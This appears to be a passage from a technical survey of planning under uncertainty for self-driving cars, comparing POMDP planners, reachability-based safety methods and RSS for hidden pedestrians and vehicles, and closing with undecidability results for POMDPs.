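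Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within 1,000 metres. Every other driver has hidden traits, including desired speed, preferred following gap and politeness. The car knows all positions and speeds exactly and infers the traits from how each driver moves.

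Collisions cannot happen in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation, because the simulated drivers always brake in time and the planner cannot choose an action that leads to a collision. They count a run as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or drops below 15 metres per second. They left out collisions because they found no suitable model of how people drive just before one, and they argue that a real car would probably have a separate crash-prevention system beneath the planner.

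They ran 5,000 simulations for each of several penalties on unsafe events. The simplest planners assumed either that every driver was average or that traits changed at random from moment to moment. Compared with these, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. It clearly outperformed QMDP only when a driver's traits were unrelated. If fast drivers also tend to follow closely, the car can infer several traits from one, and even a planner that uses only the average estimate does nearly as well as one that knows every driver's traits.

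Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planner with a deliberately wrong model of how much drivers vary. Performance fell noticeably when the simulated drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. They therefore recommend assuming too much variety rather than too little.

Other planners treat places the sensors cannot see as the main unknown. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a simulated crosswalk where an obstacle blocks part of the view, much like the van. The car observes the position and speed of each visible pedestrian and receives one constant value for each pedestrian it cannot see, so the planner still accounts for hidden pedestrians. The method solves the problem for one pedestrian at a time and combines the results. *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*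 (Bouton, 2018) explains that this sacrifices optimality, and that a neural network trained to correct the combined values reduced collisions and made driving more efficient.

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) proposes using a POMDP only to calculate how much the car should slow down as it approaches the hidden area.

*Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Hubmann, 2019), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, covers both kinds of unknown. One part deals with the intentions of crossing traffic, another with merging into narrow gaps, and a third with intersections where large areas are out of view. In the third part, the state includes "phantom" vehicles that may or may not exist in the hidden area. The planner simulates how the car's field of view will change as it moves, so it can account for the benefit of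 moving to where it can see more. In simulation, the car drove less cautiously than it did with planners that commit to a fixed series of actions, and much as it did with a planner given full knowledge of the scene.

### BoT-Drive and Vec-QMDP

Two recent planners use nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving. The planner controls the car in 15-second simulated scenes and receives a score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and rule compliance. Researchers often use a set of 1,118 regular scenes and another of 272 difficult ones.

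*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives every other vehicle a hidden intention (following its lane or changing lanes to the left or right) and a hidden driving style, such as a high or low desired speed. The car chooses among the same three manoeuvres. Following the lane lasts two seconds and a lane change lasts four, so the planner can look nine seconds ahead with only a few decisions, instead of the 45 it would need if it made one every 0.2 seconds.

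The collision penalty grows with the cube of the car's speed, so it is eight times as large at 40 mph as at 20 mph. Smaller penalties cover driving slower than desired, straying from the goal lane and changing lanes. A version of DESPOT chooses the manoeuvre, and a further step refines the path by testing it against sampled futures in which dangerous behaviour is deliberately made common.

In these tests, the simulated vehicles reacted to the planner's car, but the pedestrians did not. BoT-Drive collided in 9 of the regular scenes (0.81%), against 24 (2.15%) for PDM, a partly learned planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. In the difficult set, BoT-Drive collided in 12 scenes (4.41%) and PDM in 13 (4.78%). BoT-Drive's overall score there was five points higher, but its lead was in the progress measure (80 against 75) rather than in collisions.

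Jin and colleagues also tested BoT-Drive in 100 recorded scenes from Shanghai, each 40 seconds long. It had no collisions, while a POMDP planner that considered only high-level manoeuvres collided in 1.8% of runs. A planner that optimised the path directly collided in 10% but reached the goal about five seconds sooner. Limiting BoT-Drive to the single most likely future raised its collision rate to 2%. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is good evidence that planning for several futures helped. The rates are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests about ten runs per scene, but those runs cover only 100 traffic situations.

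*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of planning much faster. The car chooses among nine macro-actions, each combining one of three possible paths with a sideways shift of one metre left, one metre right or none. Each macro-action lasts two seconds and the planner looks eight seconds ahead, so it makes four decisions, with at most 6,561 possible sequences. The hidden variable is the future path of each road user. A neural network called QCNet predicts several possible paths, and the planner samples 64 combinations of them.

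Vec-QMDP uses the QMDP shortcut, which treats each sampled future as known after the first action. Its 64 searches are therefore independent and can run in parallel on an ordinary processor. On a server processor, it reached its best scores in 14 milliseconds, compared with 259 for HyP-DESPOT, another parallel planner, and 503 for Hi-Drive, an earlier planner by the BoT-Drive team. Predicting the other road users' paths adds about 50 milliseconds.

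Driving quality improved much less. When other traffic reacted to the vehicle, Vec-QMDP scored 93.2 on the regular scenes, compared with 93.1 for HyP-DESPOT and 93.0 for Hi-Drive. On the difficult scenes, it scored 84.2, compared with 82.8 for HyP-DESPOT and 83.1 for Hi-Drive. When other road users replayed their recorded movements, Vec-QMDP scored 99.36 for avoiding at-fault collisions on regular scenes and HyP-DESPOT scored 98.74, a difference of about seven scenes in 1,118.

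Scores stopped improving at about 14 milliseconds of planning time, even when the planner had 100. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the plans are close to optimal. Further gains on this benchmark would therefore probably have to come from a better model, such as one with better predictions or a wider choice of actions.

The Vec-QMDP paper acknowledges that QMDP cannot fully plan to gather information, as the van example showed. It argues that the usual prediction software fixes the possible futures before planning starts anyway, and that an added reward for reducing uncertainty can make up for some of the loss. With this reward, Vec-QMDP beat DESPOT 16.8 to 13.4 on a standard test in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The paper does not test the reward on driving.

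### HyPlan

*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) tests its planner on situations much closer to the van example. The benchmark, CARLA-CTS2, has about 23,000 simulated scenes of nine types, based on the most critical situations in a German study of real accidents. In every scene, a pedestrian crosses the street, sometimes from behind a parked car. The researchers used half of the scenes for testing.

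The state contains each road user's position, velocity, heading and goal. The car observes other road users' positions without error unless something blocks the view. A path planner chooses the steering, and the POMDP planner chooses whether to accelerate, hold speed or decelerate. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly and heavily penalises collisions and near misses.

HyPlan combines search with learning, as Cai, Luo and colleagues did earlier in *LeTS-Drive*. HyPlan's neural network estimates the value of a belief and assigns a confidence to that estimate, and the search stops early on branches where confidence is high. LEADER, another hybrid, learns which pedestrian behaviours the search should concentrate on.

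| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |
| LEADER (search guided by learning) | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| NavPPO (learning only) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| IS-DESPOTp (POMDP search only) | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |

The pure POMDP planner had the most crashes, even more than the planner that used only learning. HyPlan had the fewest, but its lead over LEADER was only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance even with about 11,500 test scenes. Its much lower rate of near misses is a clearer advantage. HyPlan was also the slowest to reach the goal, taking 57% longer than NavPPO, which Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Some of its safety may therefore come from driving slowly rather than from better planning. A fairer comparison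 would adjust the penalties until both planners took equally long, then count the crashes.

The version that never stopped the search early was the safest and the slowest. When the researchers turned off the step that corrects the network's confidence, the search often stopped too early, and that version was the fastest and the least safe.

### Which unknowns the planners include

Bouton observed in 2018 that POMDP work on driving focused on either intentions or occlusions but rarely both. Hubmann's thesis and HyPlan model both, but intentions are still modeled more often than occlusions.

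| Planner | Hidden intentions or traits | Road users out of view | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | pedestrians' goals | no | golf cart |
| Sunberg and Kochenderfer | drivers' traits | no | simulation |
| Hubmann | drivers' intentions | yes | simulation |
| Jin and colleagues, BoT-Drive | intentions and driving styles | no | simulation on recorded traffic |
| Pfaffmann and colleagues, HyPlan | pedestrians' goals | yes | simulation |
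| Jin and colleagues, Vec-QMDP | future paths | no | simulation on recorded traffic |

A planner whose model leaves out unseen road users gives a pedestrian behind the van a probability of zero. The expected collision penalty for driving on is then also zero, so raising the penalty will not make the car slow down. BoT-Drive and Vec-QMDP could not easily slow for her in any case, because they choose a lane and position, while a standard car-following formula sets the speed, mostly from the car's desired speed and the vehicle ahead. Both would need an extra rule or a phantom pedestrian to handle the situation in Santa Monica.

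Errors by the perception software receive even less attention. The golf cart planner, HyPlan, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation all assume exact positions for everything in view, while BoT-Drive adds random noise to the positions. In Tempe, the object's changing label was a bigger problem than its position. nuPlan gives planners a finished list of objects, so its scores cannot measure how well a planner handles perception errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) is a partial exception. It trains a policy for intersections, tests it with simulated perception error and includes an extra state for a road user who is not yet in the scene but may arrive.

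### How much depends on tuning

Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, found that a POMDP planner outperformed a hand-written rule at an intersection without traffic lights. They could balance the competing objectives by adjusting the reward, so a collision rate describes the planner only under the settings used.

Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, measured how much the settings of the search matter. They took aerial recordings of a roundabout and a three-way junction, replaced one vehicle with their simulated car and ran 50 simulations for every combination of settings. The hidden variable was the route that each of the other vehicles would take. Most settings led to no crashes at the roundabout, but crashes became common in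 any of these cases:

- The planner looked only one step ahead, with steps of half a second or less.
- It represented the belief with 100 particles or fewer.
- It simulated 500 futures or fewer per decision.
- The constant that encourages the search to try neglected actions was below 10,000, especially with one-second steps.

Beyond these thresholds, more computation brought little improvement, but the thresholds come from two junctions and may differ elsewhere. The exploration constant had also mattered in Bey and colleagues' fog simulation. With the default settings, a laptop could keep up with real time only when the steps were one second long. With quarter-second steps, the simulation took three times as long as the drive.

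At the three-way junction, the other vehicle turned away, so there was never any danger, but the car could not know this in advance. Some of the settings that caused crashes at the roundabout earned higher rewards here because the car ignored the risk and kept its speed. An engineer who tuned the planner only on this junction would have picked settings that caused crashes at the roundabout.

The crash penalty is also weaker than it looks. Kollarčík and Hanzálek set a penalty of 10,000 for a crash and 100 per step for each metre per second below the desired speed. If the desired speed is 8 metres per second, standing still incurs a penalty of 800 per step, so 13 steps of waiting are penalised more than a crash.

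Fifty runs are also too few to rule out a serious problem. A planner that crashes in 2% of such situations would have a 36% chance of getting through all 50 without a crash.

### Are these planners safer?

The best evidence for POMDP planning is that BoT-Drive collided less often when it planned for several futures than when it planned only for the most likely one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found a similar benefit, with fewer unsafe events. But HyPlan's results show that POMDP search alone does not make a planner safer than a learned one, and BoT-Drive had only one fewer collision than PDM in the difficult scenes.

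These rates also do not show how often a real car would crash. The 1,118 regular nuPlan scenes add up to less than five hours of driving, or about 116 miles at an average of 25 mph. BoT-Drive had nine collisions in that distance. Police in the United States record roughly two crashes per million miles driven, so the simulated rate is tens of thousands of times higher, although a simulator also counts light contacts that nobody would report. At the human rate, a planner would crash about once in five million such scenes, so a planner with no collisions in 1,118 scenes could still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

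HyPlan's test scenes produced about 1,400 crashes, a large sample, because the benchmark consists of critical situations. The crash rates are useful for comparing planners in those situations, but converting them to crashes per mile would require knowing how often each situation occurs on the road.

Jin and colleagues partly explain BoT-Drive's high collision rate. They point out that pedestrians in nuPlan do not react to the car, and that without the collisions this causes, the rate falls to zero in the regular scenes and 1.47%, or four scenes, in the difficult ones. The sample size remains a problem. Pfaffmann and colleagues say they are extending their tests to more traffic situations, including nuPlan. None of the three recent studies compares its collision rate with how often human drivers crash.

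Bouton explicitly lists the lack of safety guarantees as an open problem. Bouton's method varies the collision penalty, measures the collision rate and time to the goal in simulation, and picks a suitable compromise between the two. That choice is only as reliable as the measured collision rate, and a few thousand simulated scenes cannot distinguish a planner that crashes once in 100,000 scenes from one that crashes once in five million.

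## Planning for the worst case: reachable sets and safe speeds

An expected-value planner needs a probability for every danger, including very rare ones. Other engineers distrust such numbers and would let the car act only when it has a *fail-safe manoeuvre* ready, usually braking to a stop, that avoids a collision whatever other road users do within the limits of physics and traffic rules. This approach requires working out whether a hidden pedestrian is possible and how fast she could move, but not how likely she is to be there.

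Part of the distrust comes from the difficulty of measuring very low crash rates. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for fewer than one death per billion hours of driving, and argue that neither road tests nor simulation can confirm a rate that low. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of a planner almost perfectly. A new version might, once in 100 million cases, make an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model this confusion, checking it against the old version would not have revealed the omission.

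Sampling is a second source of error. Nyberg and colleagues point out that online POMDP planners have trouble with rare events because they rely on random samples. At the van, for example, only a few of the sampled scenarios contain a collision.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, argue that a car should follow its intended path only as long as it can prove that the path is safe. Most planners instead follow the path until they detect a risk, and by then a collision may be unavoidable. Orzechowski and colleagues say developers should "ensure safety first and then increase comfort and traffic flow", even if the first cars drive more cautiously as a result.

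### Reachable sets

A planner can bound the movements another driver might make, even though it cannot list them all. A road user's *reachable set* contains all the positions and speeds the road user could have at a later time under stated limits on its motion.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and its tyres allow it to accelerate, brake or turn at up to 10 metres per second squared. At a constant speed it would be 10 metres ahead after one second. Whatever the driver does, the car will be inside a circle of radius 5 metres around that point, because an acceleration $a$ shifts a vehicle by at most $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ in time $t$. After two seconds the centre of the circle is 20 metres ahead and the radius is also 20 metres. Because the radius grows with the square of time, the set of positions the car could reach soon covers the whole road.

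Orzechowski and colleagues shrink the set with a second boundary based on the road. It assumes that vehicles follow lanes, do not reverse and drive no faster than a chosen maximum, such as 110% of the speed limit. The planner keeps only the area inside both boundaries, since any vehicle that meets the assumptions behind them must be there. The software encloses this area in simple polygons that are slightly larger than it. The extra area can make the car slow down unnecessarily, but it cannot make the planner miss a possible collision.

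Matthias Althoff developed much of this method. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) counted a plan as safe if the space the car would occupy never overlapped the space that others could occupy, and they tested the method on a real automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain that the car has to check each plan as it drives because no two traffic situations are the same and there are too many to verify in advance.

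The group's best-known result is in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020). The method guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. It works as a safety layer on top of an existing planner. In tests on critical urban situations, the car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when the planner ignored all other traffic.

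### Keeping a fallback at every step

The guarantee rests on a proof by induction. If a statement is true at the start, and its truth at each step makes it true at the next, it is true at every step. The planner of Orzechowski and colleagues applies this ten times a second:

1. It plans a tenth of a second of normal driving, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre.
2. It checks the whole combination against the reachable sets of all other road users.
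3. If nothing overlaps, the car drives the first tenth of a second and stores the fail-safe manoeuvre.
4. If something overlaps, the planner tries more cautious versions. If none passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre it stored at the previous step.

The planner has already checked the stored manoeuvre against everything other road users could do, so it remains safe whatever they have done since. The car starts in a safe state with a fallback, and each step either produces a new fallback or uses the old one. The argument no longer holds if a road user leaves its reachable set, for example by driving faster than the assumed maximum.

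Choosing the fallback involves a compromise, because a car that brakes gently takes longer to stop, so the reachable sets grow larger and the planner rejects more plans. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 metres per second squared, half of what tyres can manage on dry asphalt, which stops a car from 9 metres per second in 2.25 seconds. Stopping is also not always safe, since a car halfway across a junction may need to clear it instead.

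### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the other drivers from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It limits how badly the car must expect others to behave, and requires the car to be safe against any behaviour within those limits.

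The simplest rule concerns the gap to the vehicle in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car is still accelerating and needs time to respond. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, and the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ or less. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

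Suppose both cars drive at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with $\rho = 0.2$ seconds, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car needs 27.4 metres to stop and the front car 14.1, so the safe gap is 13.3 metres. Increasing the response time $\rho$ to one second increases the gap to 34.8 metres.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula leaves exactly enough room for this response, so a rear car that starts with a safe gap never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rule for motion along the lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and a method that carries the proof over to executable code.

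The result depends heavily on $b_{\max}$, which the rear car cannot measure. If the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the proof no longer applies. An unlimited $b_{\max}$ would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would double the gap in the example to 27.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose such values, because the values determine what all drivers may expect of one another.

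The engineering association IEEE (2022) published the standard IEEE 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in certain scenarios. Its working group has since completed an amendment and a guide to finding suitable values for the assumptions. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

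RSS addresses sensing errors, but separately from its proof about driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge an error by whether it changes the self-driving car's decision. Suppose the sensors misplace a stopped car 150 metres ahead by 5 metres. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but if it puts the stopped car in the wrong lane, the self-driving car, approaching at 30 metres per second, may fail to brake when it should. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways positions relative to the lanes, not the self-driving car.

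To avoid missing objects, they want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect each one. If each system fails in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They hope this will let them support their target with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The calculation is valid only if the systems do not share a weakness. In Tempe, the shared weakness was the software that interpreted the data from both radar and lidar.

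### Phantom road users at the edge of the view

So far, the method computes reachable sets only for road users the planner knows about. To extend it to hidden ones, Orzechowski and colleagues place a *phantom*, an imaginary vehicle, at each edge of the visible area where real traffic could appear. The phantom's reachable set starts from every position along the edge, every speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and every heading within 22.5 degrees of the lane's direction, so one phantom represents every vehicle that could emerge there.

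The planner ignores edges that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or on lanes without right of way. It also ignores the lane behind the car, because a driver who hits the car from behind is at fault.

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a T-junction where a container hid traffic on the main road. Without phantoms, the car approached at 9 metres per second and saw the other vehicle only after 2.1 seconds, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, it slowed before it could see the other vehicle, then stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, the car could have slowed to about 2.4 metres per second by the point where that road came into view, then continued without stopping.

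RSS treats hidden road users more leniently. It requires the car to assume that any hidden place may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, except in situations it defines as unreasonable. Without exceptions, a car could never join a main road beside a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be about to appear, so RSS limits the speed that the car must assume for hidden traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow the car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step into its path.

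### What can still be hidden

A planner that uses only the current view ignores what the car saw earlier. In another test by Orzechowski and colleagues, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane that had been partly visible moments earlier. The planner allowed for traffic anywhere in the newly hidden area, so the car slowed more than necessary.

The remedy is to track the hidden area over time. Nyberg and colleagues keep a set of all states that an unseen road user could be in. At each step, they add every state reachable from the set in that time and remove those the sensors now show to be empty. Suppose a bus blocks the view of an empty pavement for one second, and pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. A pedestrian could then be on that pavement within 2 metres of the area that was already hidden, but no further in.

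Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much this memory helps in eight recorded Waymo scenes. They sampled possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians and kept only those whose past motion could be consistent with the earlier frames. Using 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 18% of the candidates on average, with a range of 5% to 35% depending on how much the car's own movement had revealed.

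They then searched for the worst-case hidden vehicle. For each candidate path that hit the car's planned path, the software looked for the car's best response, and it selected the hidden path that left the car worst off even with that response. It found such a vehicle in six scenes, and the car could avoid all six by changing its plan. On a scale where an undisturbed drive scores 100, the changed plans averaged 91.

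A collision with a fixed plan can therefore exaggerate the danger. But as Tan and colleagues describe the method, it chooses the car's response using the hidden vehicle's whole path. A real car would have no information about that path until the vehicle came into view, so some of the six might be harder to avoid in practice. The search found no dangerous vehicle in the other two scenes, but one could still exist. Tan and colleagues say that their results are not formal guarantees.

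### A game against a hidden pursuer

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) criticises planners that avoid the entire reachable set of a hidden road user. Such a planner looks for one path that is safe against every movement the road user could make, but the road user will make only one of them, and the car can respond after seeing which.

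They model the situation as a game between the car and a hidden pursuer that tries to hit it. While the pursuer is out of view, the car must commit to a plan without any information about it. Once the pursuer appears, both sides can see and react to each other. Two sets decide the outcome:

- The *forward hidden set* contains every state that the pursuer could have reached by a given time without the car seeing it.
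- The *danger zone* contains every state from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the car saw it and responded as well as possible.

Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can always avoid a single hidden pursuer if and only if it has a plan that avoids all other obstacles and keeps these two sets from ever overlapping. If they never overlap, the car will see any pursuer while it can still escape.

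Like a POMDP planner, the approach gives the car a reason to seek a better view, but it does not use probabilities. When overtaking a lorry on a two-way road, for example, the car can edge sideways to see oncoming traffic, as long as it can still drop back if something appears. At a simulated T-junction where parked lorries blocked part of the view, the car got through, while a planner that avoided the full reachable set always stopped before the junction.

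The theorem covers one hidden pursuer at a time, and the car still has to avoid the full reachable set of any others. The exact danger zone is usually too slow to compute while driving, so the practical version uses a larger approximation, which keeps the guarantee but makes the car somewhat more cautious.

### Hoping and preparing at a hill crest

The planner of Nyberg and colleagues combines a fallback, tracked hidden areas and a search over future views. Every 0.2 seconds it builds a tree of possible speed profiles that looks five seconds ahead in five stages. It keeps a stage only if the stage meets two conditions:

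- **Hope:** the car does not collide if visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area.
- **Prepare:** at the end of the stage, the car still has a fallback that avoids everything that visible and hidden road users could do.

The planner also checks the part of the plan that the car is about to drive against everything other road users could do. It uses this worst case only to rule plans out. Among the plans that pass, it chooses the one that minimises a cost function for the favourable case, which penalises jerky driving and departures from the desired speed. The calculation doesn't use the probability that a hidden road user is present.

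If no plan passes, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle, so the same induction applies as in Orzechowski and colleagues' work. Nyberg and colleagues sketch the argument, assuming that the car starts in a state with a safe fallback and that the computed reachable sets are exact or too large.

They tested the planner in a simulation of a single lane that leads over a hill. The view shrinks from 50 metres to 15 as the car approaches the crest, and a stationary vehicle may stand just out of sight. The fallback is to wait one planning cycle, 0.2 seconds, and then brake at 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed $v$ can stop within the visible distance $d$ if

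$$v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d,$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $b$ the braking. Solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd}$$

With 15 metres of view, the safe speed is $-1 + \sqrt{151} \approx 11.3$ metres per second, or 25 mph. At its desired speed of 15 metres per second, the car needs $3 + 22.5 = 25.5$ metres to stop. If a stationary vehicle then appeared 15 metres ahead, the car would still be moving at about 10 metres per second when it hit. On a slippery road where the car could brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe speed would drop to 8.9 metres per second.

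Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner:

| Planner | If the road is clear | If a stationary vehicle is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Checks visible road users only | stays close to the desired speed | cannot stop in time |
| Adds a safety filter that checks the chosen plan against hidden road users | brakes hard, then speeds up until the filter intervenes again | stops just in time |
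| Checks for a fallback at every stage of the search | slows down early and smoothly | stops in time |

The safety filter did not intervene for the first two seconds. At 14 or 15 metres per second, the view shrinks from 50 metres to about 25 in a little under two seconds, which is roughly when the car would reach the formula's limit. The filter then triggered emergency braking whether or not anything was there. Any plan that kept up its speed until the crest left the car without a fallback, so the third planner's search discarded those plans several seconds ahead. The best-scoring plan that remained was to ease off early, which avoided the emergency braking.

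The experiment clearly shows that a planner should account for its own safety check. But it covers a single scenario with only forward movement along a lane, so it shows little about how the planner would cope on a busy street.

The guarantee rules out collisions only with rule-abiding hidden road users, and only if the car correctly detects everything in view and brakes as modelled. It does not cover a vehicle coming over the crest on the wrong side of the road, because the simulated traffic only moves forwards.

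### The worst-case verdict at the van

The crest formula is not enough at the parked van, because the hidden pedestrian may be right beside the car's path instead of 15 metres ahead. Suppose the path runs 1.5 metres from the side of the van, a pedestrian moves at no more than 2 metres per second, and the car detects her as soon as she clears the van. She can be in its path 0.75 seconds later. If the car is still moving by then, she could have stepped out at exactly the moment that puts her just in front of it. The car must therefore be able to stop within 0.75 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that limits it to

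$$5 \times (0.75 - 0.2) = 2.75 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 6 mph. If she might run at 3 metres per second, the limit is 1.5, or about 3 mph.

This is in effect the creeping action from the expected-value example, and the worst-case planner chooses it at any belief above zero. After two empty frames, it still creeps, which removes a 0.18% chance of a collision but has a slightly higher expected cost than driving on. It would also creep at a belief of 0.05%, where driving on would cost 0.1 and creeping still about 2.

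In return, the wrong detection rate that misled the expected-value planner does not affect the worst-case planner, which does not use a detection rate.

The safe speed depends on which behaviours the designer counts as possible. RSS as published allows the car to assume that a pedestrian behind a parked van will not step out, so the car may pass at normal speed. Its limits can vary with the location, so a regulator could set stricter ones near schools. The method of Orzechowski and colleagues would also let the car pass, because its phantoms are vehicles in lanes, which would not emerge from behind a parked van. Under "legal safety", the speed depends on whether stepping out there breaks the traffic rules in the model. In Santa Monica, the assumption about whether a pedestrian could step out could have determined whether the car drove at walking pace or 17 mph.

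The planner must also treat the space behind the van as hidden, even though the detector can sometimes make out a head or feet there. If it took a single empty frame as proof that nobody was there, it would wrongly lift the speed limit in 40% of the cases where a pedestrian was present.

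## What can be proved about a POMDP, and what no algorithm can decide

Researchers in formal verification, which proves programs and machines correct, model the car, its sensors and its surroundings as a POMDP. They then state a property, such as "the car has at least a 99.9% probability of getting past the van without a collision", and use a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm to prove that some policy satisfies it. Unlike a test in simulation, the proof covers every future that the model allows, including those too rare to appear in a few thousand runs.

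### A question that no algorithm can answer

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold. The problem is *undecidable*, meaning that any program for it will give a wrong answer or run forever on some inputs, however fast the computer.

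Their proof starts from an older result about *probabilistic finite automata*. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state, and it accepts the string if it finishes in a designated state. The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether any string has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that this problem is undecidable.

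Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, describe such automata as POMDPs with a single observation. Each symbol becomes an action, each internal state a hidden state, and the accepting state the goal. Since the sensor always returns the same output, the decision-maker learns nothing from it, and a plan is a fixed list of actions. An algorithm that could answer the question for every POMDP could therefore also solve the emptiness problem.

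Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, explains a proof of the older result by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton. The proof uses a simple computer with two counters, which a program can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. Such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide whether a given program on it will ever stop. The proof builds an automaton that reads a record of the machine's run and checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the machine stopping.

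An automaton can easily check most of the record, but it cannot store the counters, because they may grow beyond any fixed memory. Instead, it compares them by flipping coins. Suppose one block of the record has 10 symbols and the next has 22, when the two should be equal. The automaton flips a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. It also flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either block.

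The red coin comes up heads on all of its 20 flips about once in a million attempts. The blue and green coins each need 32 heads in a row, so one or the other gets all heads only about once in two billion attempts. All heads on red or orange is evidence that the blocks differ, and all heads on blue or green is evidence that they match. If the blocks are equal, all four coins have the same number of flips, so both results are equally likely. The automaton also tracks the difference in block lengths modulo 12, which catches unequal blocks whose lengths are too close for the coins to separate.

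The automaton reads many copies of the record. It accepts when all the comparisons in one copy give "same", and rejects once all the comparisons have given "different" in ten copies. For a genuine record the two outcomes are equally likely, so ten "different" results come before the first "same" in only one of 1,024 cases. If the machine never stops, every record contains an error, which makes "different" more than 2,000 times as likely as "same". Some string is therefore accepted with probability above 99% if the machine stops, and no string is accepted with probability above 1% if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart could decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

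In general, no algorithm can approximate a POMDP's highest probability of reaching a goal even to within one third, according to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Undecidability also arises in small models. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructed a seven-state automaton for which the emptiness problem is undecidable even when only the starting probabilities vary.

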